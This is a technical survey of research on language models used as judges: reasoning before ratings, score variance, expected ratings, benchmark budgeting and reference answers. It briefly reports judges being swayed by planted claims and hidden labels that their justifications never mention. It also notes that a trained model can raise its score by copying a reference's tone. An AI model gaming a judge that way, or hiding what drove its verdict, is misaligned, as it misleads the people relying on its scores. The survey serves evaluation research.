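### Longer reasoning and the type of task

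Many recent models can reason at length before their visible output. Such a model can reason before giving a rating even when the prompt asks for the rating first, so the order of the visible fields should matter less.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, turned this reasoning on and off in small Qwen3 models. The judges chose between two responses to prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as better. They saw each pair in both orders. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the percentages of correct choices were:

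| Category | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with a rubric | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

Reasoning helped most on the reasoning category and on difficult chat responses, which differed only subtly. On safety, a rubric that spelled out what counts as a proper refusal helped more than reasoning did. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50%, worse than guessing, on hard chat and safety even with reasoning on.

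*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, and helped little or did harm on safety and knowledge questions. Averaged over the paper's evaluation data, it raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The prompts asked for an explanation before the verdict both with and without reasoning, so these gains measure what long reasoning adds to a short justification.

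In one of their cases, two solutions to a mathematics problem differed on how many factors of 7 to count. Without reasoning, the judge chose the solution explained in more detail, which had miscounted the contribution of 49. With reasoning, it calculated the number itself, 7 + 1 = 8, and chose the correct solution. In a 2023 test of mathematics grading, Zheng and colleagues had already found that working through the problem first helped.

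Reasoning led to a worse judgment in another case, a medical multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The judge chose correctly without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it digressed into tuning-fork frequencies, concluded that a wrong option was correct, and rejected the better response.

Estimates of how much extra computation reasoning takes depend on what researchers measure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues counted generated tokens and found that the two larger models produced about 6 times as many with reasoning, and the smallest 19 times as many. Jayarao and colleagues measured total computation, which also includes reading the prompt, and found that their 4-billion-parameter model used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much with reasoning.

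A judge can save some of these tokens by reasoning only when it helps, but the models that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested were bad at deciding when to reason. Asked whether they needed to reason about a given comparison, they answered yes more than 99% of the time. A small separate network, trained on past judgments, was more selective. With a pair of Llama-based judges, it reached 80.4% accuracy using 2.5 times the tokens of the non-reasoning judge, compared with 79.9% accuracy and 4.1 times the tokens when the judge reasoned every time.

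These studies give only indirect support for asking a judge to justify its score first when it rates essays or advice. The largest gains came mostly from tasks where the judge could check a result. The judges also chose between two answers instead of scoring each one separately, so the studies don't show whether reasoning first makes an individual score more accurate.

### Steadier scores

Because the wording of a justification varies from call to call, the repeat variance has two parts when the justification comes first:

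variance of the rating = average variance for a fixed justification + variance between the average ratings that different justifications lead to

In the job interview example, suppose half of the justifications mention the missing advice about practising and lead to a 5 or a 6 with equal probability. The other half overlook it and lead to a 7 or an 8, again with equal probability. Once the judge has written its justification, the score has a variance of only 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5 points. But the two groups average 5.5 and 7.5, which adds a variance of 1, so the standard deviation over repeated calls is about 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues found that a written justification tends to narrow the score distribution, so the distribution from a single call can make the rating look more certain than it is.

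*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a judge's scores varied when it rated the same machine-written literature surveys several times. The test used a 10-point scale and two families of judge models, with and without explanations. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score.

| Judge | Explanation | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
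|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Yes | 0.041 | 0.49% |
| GPT | No | 0.023 | 0.279% |
| MiMo | Yes | 0.077 | 1.03% |
| MiMo | No | 0.020 | 0.244% |

Asking for an explanation almost quadrupled the standard deviation for MiMo and nearly doubled it for GPT. Yang and colleagues therefore used MiMo without explanations as their main judge. But all four standard deviations are small. The two best survey-writing systems in the study differed by 0.27 points, several times the largest standard deviation in the table. The test also compared rating with and without an explanation, rather than explaining before and after the rating, and it measured only repeatability.

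The experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues support the same conclusion. When their judges checked the same answer against the same criterion five times, verdicts without a critique were the most repeatable.

Explanations can still make a judge more consistent in other respects. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested whether verdicts stay logically consistent across related comparisons, for example when the two answers swap places. Removing the explanation before the verdict made most judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while a few stronger models, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly.

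Longer reasoning also reduced position bias in the experiment by Jayarao and colleagues. The 4-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders in 91.3% of cases with longer reasoning, up from 83.4%.

A user who wants the same rating on every call may do better without asking for a justification. A justification is more likely to help when the judge is a weaker model and its verdicts need to stay the same when the answers swap places.

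### Whether the justification drives the rating

Asking for the justification first allows it to influence the rating, rather than only defend a rating already given. The justification may still leave out the real reasons for the rating, and the judge may have favoured one rating from the start and written a justification to match.

There is good evidence that claims in the text before a verdict can change it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) planted notes about the correct verdict in the material given to judges. Stating that there was a problem affected the verdict much more than only asking the judge to check for it, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". On four of five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did.

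The effect was about half as large when the researchers inserted the note as a model's own turn partway through. This setup is probably the closest match to a judge reading its own justification. The result supports the idea that a confident but wrong critique can skew the verdict that follows, although a judge may treat a planted note differently from its own writing.

Other experiments show that justifications can leave out what influenced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached irrelevant labels to the answers, such as a date or a source. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently favoured answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950, and answers attributed to humans over those attributed to language models or unknown sources. The models' justifications never mentioned the labels.

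*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measures how often verdicts change when the labels switch places and how often the justification mentions the labels. But its output format puts the verdict before the justification, so a justification that omits the labels doesn't show what would happen if the judge wrote the justification first.

Agreement between a justification and its verdict is also weak evidence that the justification caused the verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues had another language model check whether each justification supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, the two agreed more often when the justification came after the verdict and so could not have influenced it.

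Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make judges commit to evidence before deciding. They had five small open-weight models compare pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. They then added labels, some true and some false, that attributed a summary to a language model or to older software.

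In the evidence-first procedure, the judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing specific passages. It then scores each summary using only these notes, which it can no longer change, and the total scores decide the verdict.

Without labels, judges using the evidence-first procedure correctly declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, while judges that gave a direct verdict almost never did. When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, the direct judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, compared with 5% to 22% under the evidence-first procedure.

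Just telling the judges to consider the four criteria worked less well. The judges declared ties in 71% to 84% of cases, but still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts after the reveal. They were also more easily swayed by padding than the direct judges. The prompt for this version still listed the verdict before the explanation, so the judges didn't have to write about the criteria before giving a verdict.

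The better results of the evidence-first procedure can't all come from that order, with evidence before the rating. The procedure also splits the task into several steps and adds up separate scores, which makes ties more likely. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check a justification without knowing whether it caused the rating. If a judge says an answer omits a drug's side effect, the auditor can look for that side effect in the answer. A remark that the answer is "more complete" gives the auditor much less to check.

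*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) turns this distinction into a test for pairwise judges. A justification passes if it names a specific, substantive weakness in the rejected answer or a real strength in the chosen one. It fails if it makes only general statements or relies on surface features such as formatting. The test covers only correct verdicts, so it can't show how often judges give specific and convincing reasons for wrong ones.

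Justifications for wrong verdicts can be especially useful to an auditor. In the factors-of-7 case, the judge explained its wrong choice by praising the solution's detailed explanations. An auditor who read that would have known to check the count, but would not have known where to look from the verdict alone. The justification can serve this purpose whether it comes before or after the rating. In either order, an auditor would miss the effect of a label that the judge never mentions. Finding that effect takes an experiment that changes the label and compares the verdicts.

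## Averaging ratings and using the judge's score probabilities

A single rating is one draw from the judge's score distribution. A user who wants more information can sample the rating n times and take the average. If the software returns the judge's probabilities, one call is enough to compute the expected rating, the sum of each possible rating times its probability:

expected rating = Σ r × P(r)

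The average of many sampled ratings approaches this number. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two answers:

| Answer | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most likely rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.7 |

At temperature 0, the judge gives both answers a 7 on every call. With one draw each at temperature 1, A scores higher 56% of the time, the answers tie 33% of the time, and B scores higher 11% of the time. Averaging eight draws per answer reduces the chance of ranking B first to about 2%. A has the higher expected rating, which can be computed from one call per answer.

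*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses the sampling method. It requests eight ratings of each answer in a single call, which sends the prompt only once, and picks the answer with the highest average rating.

The benefit of each extra call shrinks quickly. In Yagubyan's pairwise experiment, a majority vote over about three calls matched the 50-call majority 90% of the time, but reaching 95% took eleven. On easy questions, one call was enough for 90% and three for 95%.

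Neither averaging ratings nor using the judge's score probabilities corrects a judge that tends to grade too harshly or too leniently. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) took the median of repeated grades for music analysis answers. The grades were still too harsh with one prompting method and too lenient with another.

### More questions or more repeats

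A benchmark score is an average over questions, so a user with a fixed budget has to choose between grading more questions and grading each one more often. Suppose a benchmark has m questions drawn at random from a large pool, and the judge grades each answer n times. Each rating is the sum of the overall mean, a question effect and a random error. Averaging the n ratings of one answer leaves the question effect alone and divides the variance of the random error by n. Averaging over m independent questions then divides everything by m:

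variance of the benchmark mean = (question variance + repeat variance / n) / m

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived the same formula for models that answer each question several times. If the judge instead regrades one fixed answer per question several times, any randomness in that answer counts as part of the question variance, and regrading can't reduce it.

As an example, take a 10-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between questions and 0.6 points between repeats. The variances are then 1.44 and 0.36. The standard error is the typical distance between the benchmark mean and the mean over the whole pool of questions:

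| Questions | Repeats per question | Grading calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.124 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.120 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.067 |

Using 300 extra calls on new questions halves the error, while using them on repeats reduces it by 8%. New questions are the better use of calls for any values of the two variances, because with a fixed number of calls N = m × n, the formula becomes (n × question variance + repeat variance) / N, which is smallest when n is 1.

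Repeated grading makes more sense when questions are scarce or expensive. If each new question and its answer cost as much as c grading calls, the best number of repeats is √(c × repeat variance / question variance). In the example, four repeats are best only if a new question costs as much as 64 gradings, which is plausible when experts have to write the questions.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the two variances for language models on a coding benchmark. Between 59% and 95% of the variance in scores came from differences between problems. Even unlimited reruns could therefore remove only 5% to 41% of the variance.

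With enough questions, random error almost disappears from the mean score. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, used GPT-OSS-120B at temperature 0.7 to score 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Depending on the model, 86% to 90% of the answers got the same score every time, and the mean score varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, the mean score can stay nearly the same between runs even when individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts in two identical runs at temperature 0. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Someone who uses individual verdicts, for example to find the questions on which a model fails, needs repeated runs even if one run is enough to estimate the benchmark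 mean.

Repeats also reduce variance by a larger percentage when two models are compared on the same questions. Miller recommends computing the difference between the models' scores on each question, because difficulty that affects both models then largely cancels out. If the two models' question effects in the example have a correlation of 0.75, the difference on one question has a variance of 1.44, with 0.72 from the questions and 0.72 from random error. Four repeats would cut this to 0.90, a reduction of 37.5%, compared with 15% for a single model's mean. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also splits the variance of such differences between questions and repeats.

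A judge may also favour particular models across all questions, and adding questions or repeats won't correct this. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliably MT-Bench separates models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two judges with 30 questions reached a reliability of 0.75, while a single judge needed 77 questions to match them. A single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions.

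### The mean against the most likely rating

An expected rating breaks ties between answers, but it might rank them in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers with a known preference, taken from RewardBench and from MT-Bench questions on which the human raters were unanimous. They gave the judge one point for a correct choice and half a point for a tie.

They used four judges and three formats: scoring each answer separately, scoring both in one prompt, and naming the better one. Each judge worked with and without a short explanation before its judgment. With four RewardBench categories and MT-Bench, this made 120 cases, and the mean of the distribution was more accurate than the most likely judgment in 92 of them. For separately scored answers on RewardBench, the accuracies in percent were:

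| Judge | Explanation first, most likely | Explanation first, mean | No explanation, most likely | No explanation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Most of the mean's advantage over the most likely rating came from ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean chose correctly on 72% of those. Since a tie already earns half a point, this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, of the total gain of 4.0. Llama's most likely ratings tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean was right on 69% of those, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points. The probabilities therefore help identify the better answer, although the mean still gets more than a quarter of the tied pairs wrong.

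A finer scale was no substitute for taking the mean rating. When Wang and colleagues let the judges rate from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Subtracting a penalty from the mean when the distribution reached far down the scale helped a little, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the nine-point scale from 88.0% to 88.4%.

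Probabilities can also help when a judge's pairwise verdict changes with the order of the answers. In one test on RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B could choose either answer or declare a tie. Taking its most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two, which ignores how sure the judge was, gave an accuracy of 56.7%. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%.

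### One justification or several

When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, writing an explanation before the score reduced the average standard deviation of its score distributions from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale (from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length). When the score was the mean of the distribution, judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of the 40 scoring comparisons. When judges instead named the better answer, the explanation helped every judge except GPT-4o on RewardBench, and without it Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

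The distribution after one justification leaves out the variation between justifications. In the job interview example, one call would give an expected rating of 5.5 or 7.5, depending on whether the justification mentioned the missing advice. The expected rating over all possible justifications is 6.5.

To capture this variation, a user can sample k justifications at a temperature above 0, compute the expected rating after each, and average the results:

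estimate = (expected rating after justification 1 + … + expected rating after justification k) / k

If one justification leads to 5.5 and another to 7.5, the user can see that the judge is unsure. With k justifications, the estimate in this example has a standard error of 1/√k points, which is 0.50 for four. Averaging four sampled ratings, each with its own justification, would give 0.56. The probabilities add little here because most of the variation comes from the justifications.

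Wang and colleagues generated only one justification per judgment, at temperature 0, and list combining many as something they did not try. Their result therefore favours direct scoring over scoring after one short justification. Chiang and Lee got their best correlations with human ratings by asking for an analysis first, and they averaged 20 outputs per item. The number of outputs may be one reason the two studies' results differ, though they also used different judges and tasks.

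For benchmarks in general, Miller similarly recommends using the probabilities if the model answers directly and sampling repeatedly if it reasons first. He warns against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between repeated answers to the same question is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the variance between repeated answers falls to zero but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total for one answer per question is unchanged and repeated sampling can no longer reduce it.

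### Scores from inside the judge

Girrbach and colleagues proposed three scores based on a judge's internal signals to remedy unstable and tied ratings. The first, which they call a probability-weighted score, is the expected rating on a scale from 1 to 10. The second is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The third comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations just before it writes the rating. All three give the same score every time for the same input, apart from small numerical differences in the software.

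They compared these with ordinary ratings from 1 to 10 on ten sets of answer pairs, breaking ties at random. Some of the sets recorded the preferences of people and others those of GPT-4. The table shows the average percentage of pairs in the correct order, with probes for the three smaller judges only:

| Judge | Ordinary rating | Expected rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
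| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | – |
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

The expected rating added 4 to 6 points for the first three judges. It failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained for judging, because Prometheus didn't follow the instruction to output only a number. For Qwen3 14B it was worse than the ordinary rating. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models write 10 as two tokens, a 1 and a 0, so the probability of a 10 can be mistaken for the probability of a 1. A scale that ends at 9 or lower avoids this problem.

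The expected rating matched graded scores no better than the ordinary rating did. Its correlation with single ratings by people or GPT-4, averaged over several sets of these ratings, was 0.59 for Phi-4, 0.60 for Llama and 0.64 for Selene, compared with 0.59, 0.61 and 0.63 for the ordinary rating. Correlation probably depends mostly on the large differences between good and bad answers, which whole numbers already capture.

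The gain was larger when the judge ranked many answers to the same prompt. Girrbach and colleagues collected answers from 22 models to 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking with one by GPT-5-Mini. The rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene. Since the target ranking came from another language model, these figures don't measure agreement with human rankings.

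### One-token scoring for Apertus 1.5

In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used expected ratings to train Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Switzerland. To get pairs of good and bad answers for training, they had 24 models answer each prompt and a judge, Qwen3-235B, score all 6.2 million answers.

The judge scored each answer in four separate calls, one each for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. In each call, it generated only one token, without a justification or hidden reasoning, and the software restricted that token to the digits 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the five digits to add up to 1 and computed the expected rating. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5 would give a rating of 4.1. The answer's final score was the average of its four expected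 ratings, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a training pair.

Averaging the four scores probably removed little error, because their pairwise correlations were 0.84 to 0.92. In a later training stage, Xu and colleagues scored only helpfulness and switched to a newer, much smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B. On JudgeBench, its helpfulness scores identified the better answer 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the larger judge.

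Scores remained compressed even with expected ratings. Of the answers chosen as best, 86.5% scored between 4.9 and 5.0, and half scored at least 4.998. Whole-number ratings would have given most of these answers a 5, so the decimals often decided which answer won, and such small differences may have little to do with quality. The difference between the best and worst answers in each pair was much more reliable, averaging 3.77 points out of a possible 4.

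Computing the score this way doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own writing either. Qwen3-235B was also one of the 24 models that wrote the answers. It wrote 21.6% of the winning answers, more than any other model, although the larger Qwen3.5-397B had a slightly higher average score. Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out self-preference.

### Judges that don't reveal their probabilities

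Xu and colleagues could read every probability because they used an open model. Many commercial interfaces return only text, so their users have to estimate the expected rating by sampling. For answer A in the first example, the average of eight sampled ratings has a standard error of 0.23 points.

Each repeated call has to generate a new response. Anand sent requests through a gateway that stored earlier responses, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as exact copies, so the variance between repeats appeared to be zero. Anand noticed the problem because the copies had the same response identifier.

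Some judges give the same score every time even without such a fault. In a pilot with 20 responses, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) found that the scores did not change between two runs, so averaging them would have added nothing. The main study instead had the judge score 210 responses with three wordings of the instructions, which can reveal variation that does not appear when the same call is repeated.

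In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), averaging the scores from different wordings also worked better than taking the most common score. On three datasets, the average score correlated with human ratings at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the most common score. Keeping only the items on which more than half of the wordings gave the same score raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, but this leaves out the items on which the judge was least consistent. When the researchers put those items back with their average scores, the result beat plain averaging on only one dataset.

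## Showing the judge a reference answer

Averaging can't supply a fact that the judge lacks. In one case from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, a user asked how Anthropic had implemented a feature called Streamable HTTP. Most of the roughly 14,000-token answer described a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max confused the two and rated the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

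A reference answer in the prompt supplies facts that the judge may lack or fail to work out, and it shows what an answer that deserves a high score looks like. Such an example matters because judges tend to score generously without a reference. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to most answers looking strong in isolation.

In the job interview example, suppose the reference advises the user to research the company, practise likely questions and prepare some questions to ask. With this reference, the judge can easily see that the candidate doesn't mention practising, and two short tips no longer look like a complete answer. But another candidate might suggest bringing samples of earlier work, which is good advice that the reference leaves out. A judge that uses the reference as a checklist would give no credit for that advice.

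### References as a source of facts

In an early test of reference answers in 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, on their answers to ten mathematics questions. They showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted a failure whenever it accepted a wrong answer as correct. GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 with an instruction to reason first, and in 3 with a reference answer in the prompt.

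GPT-4 wrote the reference answers itself, so they contained nothing it couldn't work out. In one example, it could solve an elementary problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it when it was judging. The reference probably helped because GPT-4 had worked out the solution before it saw the candidate answers. The test used only ten questions and a model that is now long out of date, so it is mainly of historical interest.

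A reference written by the judge is less useful when the judge can't answer the question. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 160 business and finance questions written by professionals in the field and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered the questions, and human annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or, if it contained any mistake, incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

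Five of the six models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person. The table shows how well three of these models agreed with the annotators when the models marked one answer at a time. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could the judge answer the question? | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human reference |
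|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges' verdicts were little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A human reference helped most on these questions. It could make Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, a better judge than GPT-4o was without a reference. The judges could already reason before each verdict, and each verdict was the majority of five calls, so neither technique had made up for the missing knowledge.

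Judges without a reference also tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this when they tested judges in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. In the most extreme setting, adding the reference reversed 85% of the judge's decisions about whether answers were correct. On a subset that people had also marked, the changes generally brought the judge closer to the human verdicts.

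### Who wrote the reference and whether it is right

Krumdick and colleagues also compared references from different sources, using only questions where people had confirmed that GPT-4o's answer was correct. Across the five judges, agreement with the annotators was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers as references, and 0.46 without a reference. The first two figures have margins of error of 0.06 and 0.07, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

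The researchers then edited the human references, keeping the style but adding mistakes that changed the final answer. Agreement fell to 0.21, well below the result without any reference. It was higher, at 0.50, with references taken at random from other questions. A judge can probably tell when a reference is about another question, but a small mistake in a relevant reference is easy to miss.

References by other models can also improve judging on tasks without one correct answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave eleven weaker judges references written by GPT-4o. The judges compared pairs of answers from five datasets with human preferences, covering conversation, summarisation and other instructions. The percentages of pairs on which the judges chose the answer that people preferred were:

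| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no reference | 72.3 |
| Detailed prompt, no reference | 73.7 |
| Judge's own reference, little guidance | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o reference, little guidance | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o reference, detailed guidance | 79.1 |

Just adding GPT-4o's answer to the prompt helped little. The best prompt told the judge to check each answer's facts against the reference and to consider how the reference met the user's request. With this prompt, judges also agreed with each other on 81.4% of pairs, up from 76.6% without a reference.

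The gain varied between datasets. On one with deliberately misleading answers, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 74.9%. On MT-Bench, the best prompt reached 76.7%, but another research group's prompt without a reference had already reached 76.5%. Better instructions can therefore sometimes raise accuracy as much as a reference does.

### References and rubrics for long answers

A judge of long texts can be given a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer, instead of a reference or alongside one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* compared a plain prompt with prompts that added a rubric, a reference, or both. The texts averaged more than 9,000 tokens. The references included model answers, expert reports and other evidence, depending on the task.

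The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over seven judge models, one of which ran both with and without long reasoning. For most tasks, accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge ordered as the experts did, including ties. For checking final answers, it is the share of correct verdicts.

| Task | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, DeepResearch Bench | 54.8 | 70.8 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
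| Research reports, RealDeepResearch | 41.8 | 47.9 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 54.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| Checking the final answer of a long analysis | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 78.4 |
| Medical reviews, insight | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| Average | 52.6 | 55.4 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

The benchmark also includes creative writing, for which there were no suitable references. The table leaves it out so that all four averages cover the same tasks. Including it raises the plain average to 53.3%.

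The reference prompt has the highest average, but about three quarters of its advantage over the plain prompt comes from one task, checking final answers, where the judge mostly has to see whether two results match. Without that task, the averages are 52.2% for the plain prompt, 55.5% with a rubric, 54.1% with a reference and 53.7% with both. For research reports, a rubric helped more than a reference.

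A rubric can describe qualities that many different reports share, while a reference shows only one way to write the report. That may explain the result for research reports, but it doesn't explain why rubrics made judgments of survey content and medical insight worse. Those rubrics may have directed the judges to the wrong features.

Combining the two aids also lengthens the prompt. Some prompts, especially those with both aids, exceeded the judge's input limit, and the researchers counted every failed call as an error. On survey structure, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 71.5% with a rubric but 15.5% with both. A drop this large may reflect failed calls or ties more than poor judgment.

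### Good answers that differ from the reference

A reference rarely contains everything a good answer could include. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that a judge comparing short factual answers with references made 71 errors in 624 verdicts. It accepted a wrong answer in 5 cases and rejected a right one in the other 66, mostly because the reference was incomplete. The judge was therefore reliable when it accepted an answer as matching the reference, but much less so when it rejected one.

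The same paper looked at 26 answers that annotators judged factually correct but the dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that received facts retrieved from other sources gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

The problem is worse when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judges the original article raised the share of their complaints that pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of that gain. The judges may have treated details as errors because the reference omitted them, even though the article supported them.

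The judge did no better with only the reference summary than with neither the reference nor the source. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faulty and error-free items, was 0.552 with only the reference and 0.565 with neither text, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. For summaries and other texts based on a source, it is better to show the judge the source than a reference.

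Kumar and colleagues give an example of an error that a judge can detect only by seeing the source. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a model replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. When the judge saw only the reply, it found no fault with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it found a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot in them and flagged the error.

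### Rewarding resemblance

Some prompts tell the judge to favour answers that resemble the reference. Shi and colleagues' most successful prompt asks how closely each answer matches the reference and discourages content that goes beyond it. Under this prompt, the tip about bringing samples of earlier work in the job interview example would count against an answer.

They also tested a prompt that made similarity to the reference, in both meaning and style, the main criterion. Its average accuracy was 77.7%, only 1.4 percentage points below their best prompt. Resemblance to a GPT-4o answer predicted human preferences quite well on these datasets. But the weaker judges were using a reference from a stronger model, so answers closer to the reference were usually better. A judge that follows this prompt penalises an answer for differing from the reference even when the answer is better.

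When the judge's scores are used for training, a model can also easily raise its score by copying the tone and layout of the references without learning to give better advice. Instructing the judge in the prompt to check facts against the reference and to accept other approaches can reduce this risk, although none of these experiments tested that instruction on its own.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

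A judge may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and asked judges to mark answers strictly against the reference shown. In one example, the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper was changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. An answer naming Joyce John II should then count as correct.

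Half of the answers in each test matched the reference shown, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. On science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Long reasoning also seems to help. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version that reasons at length fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. Across judges, the typical error was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference.

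The judges didn't have this problem when the replacement matched their own answers. They could follow a reference, but often didn't when it contradicted those answers. Telling the judges to reason first, giving them examples and writing more detailed instructions helped only to a limited extent.

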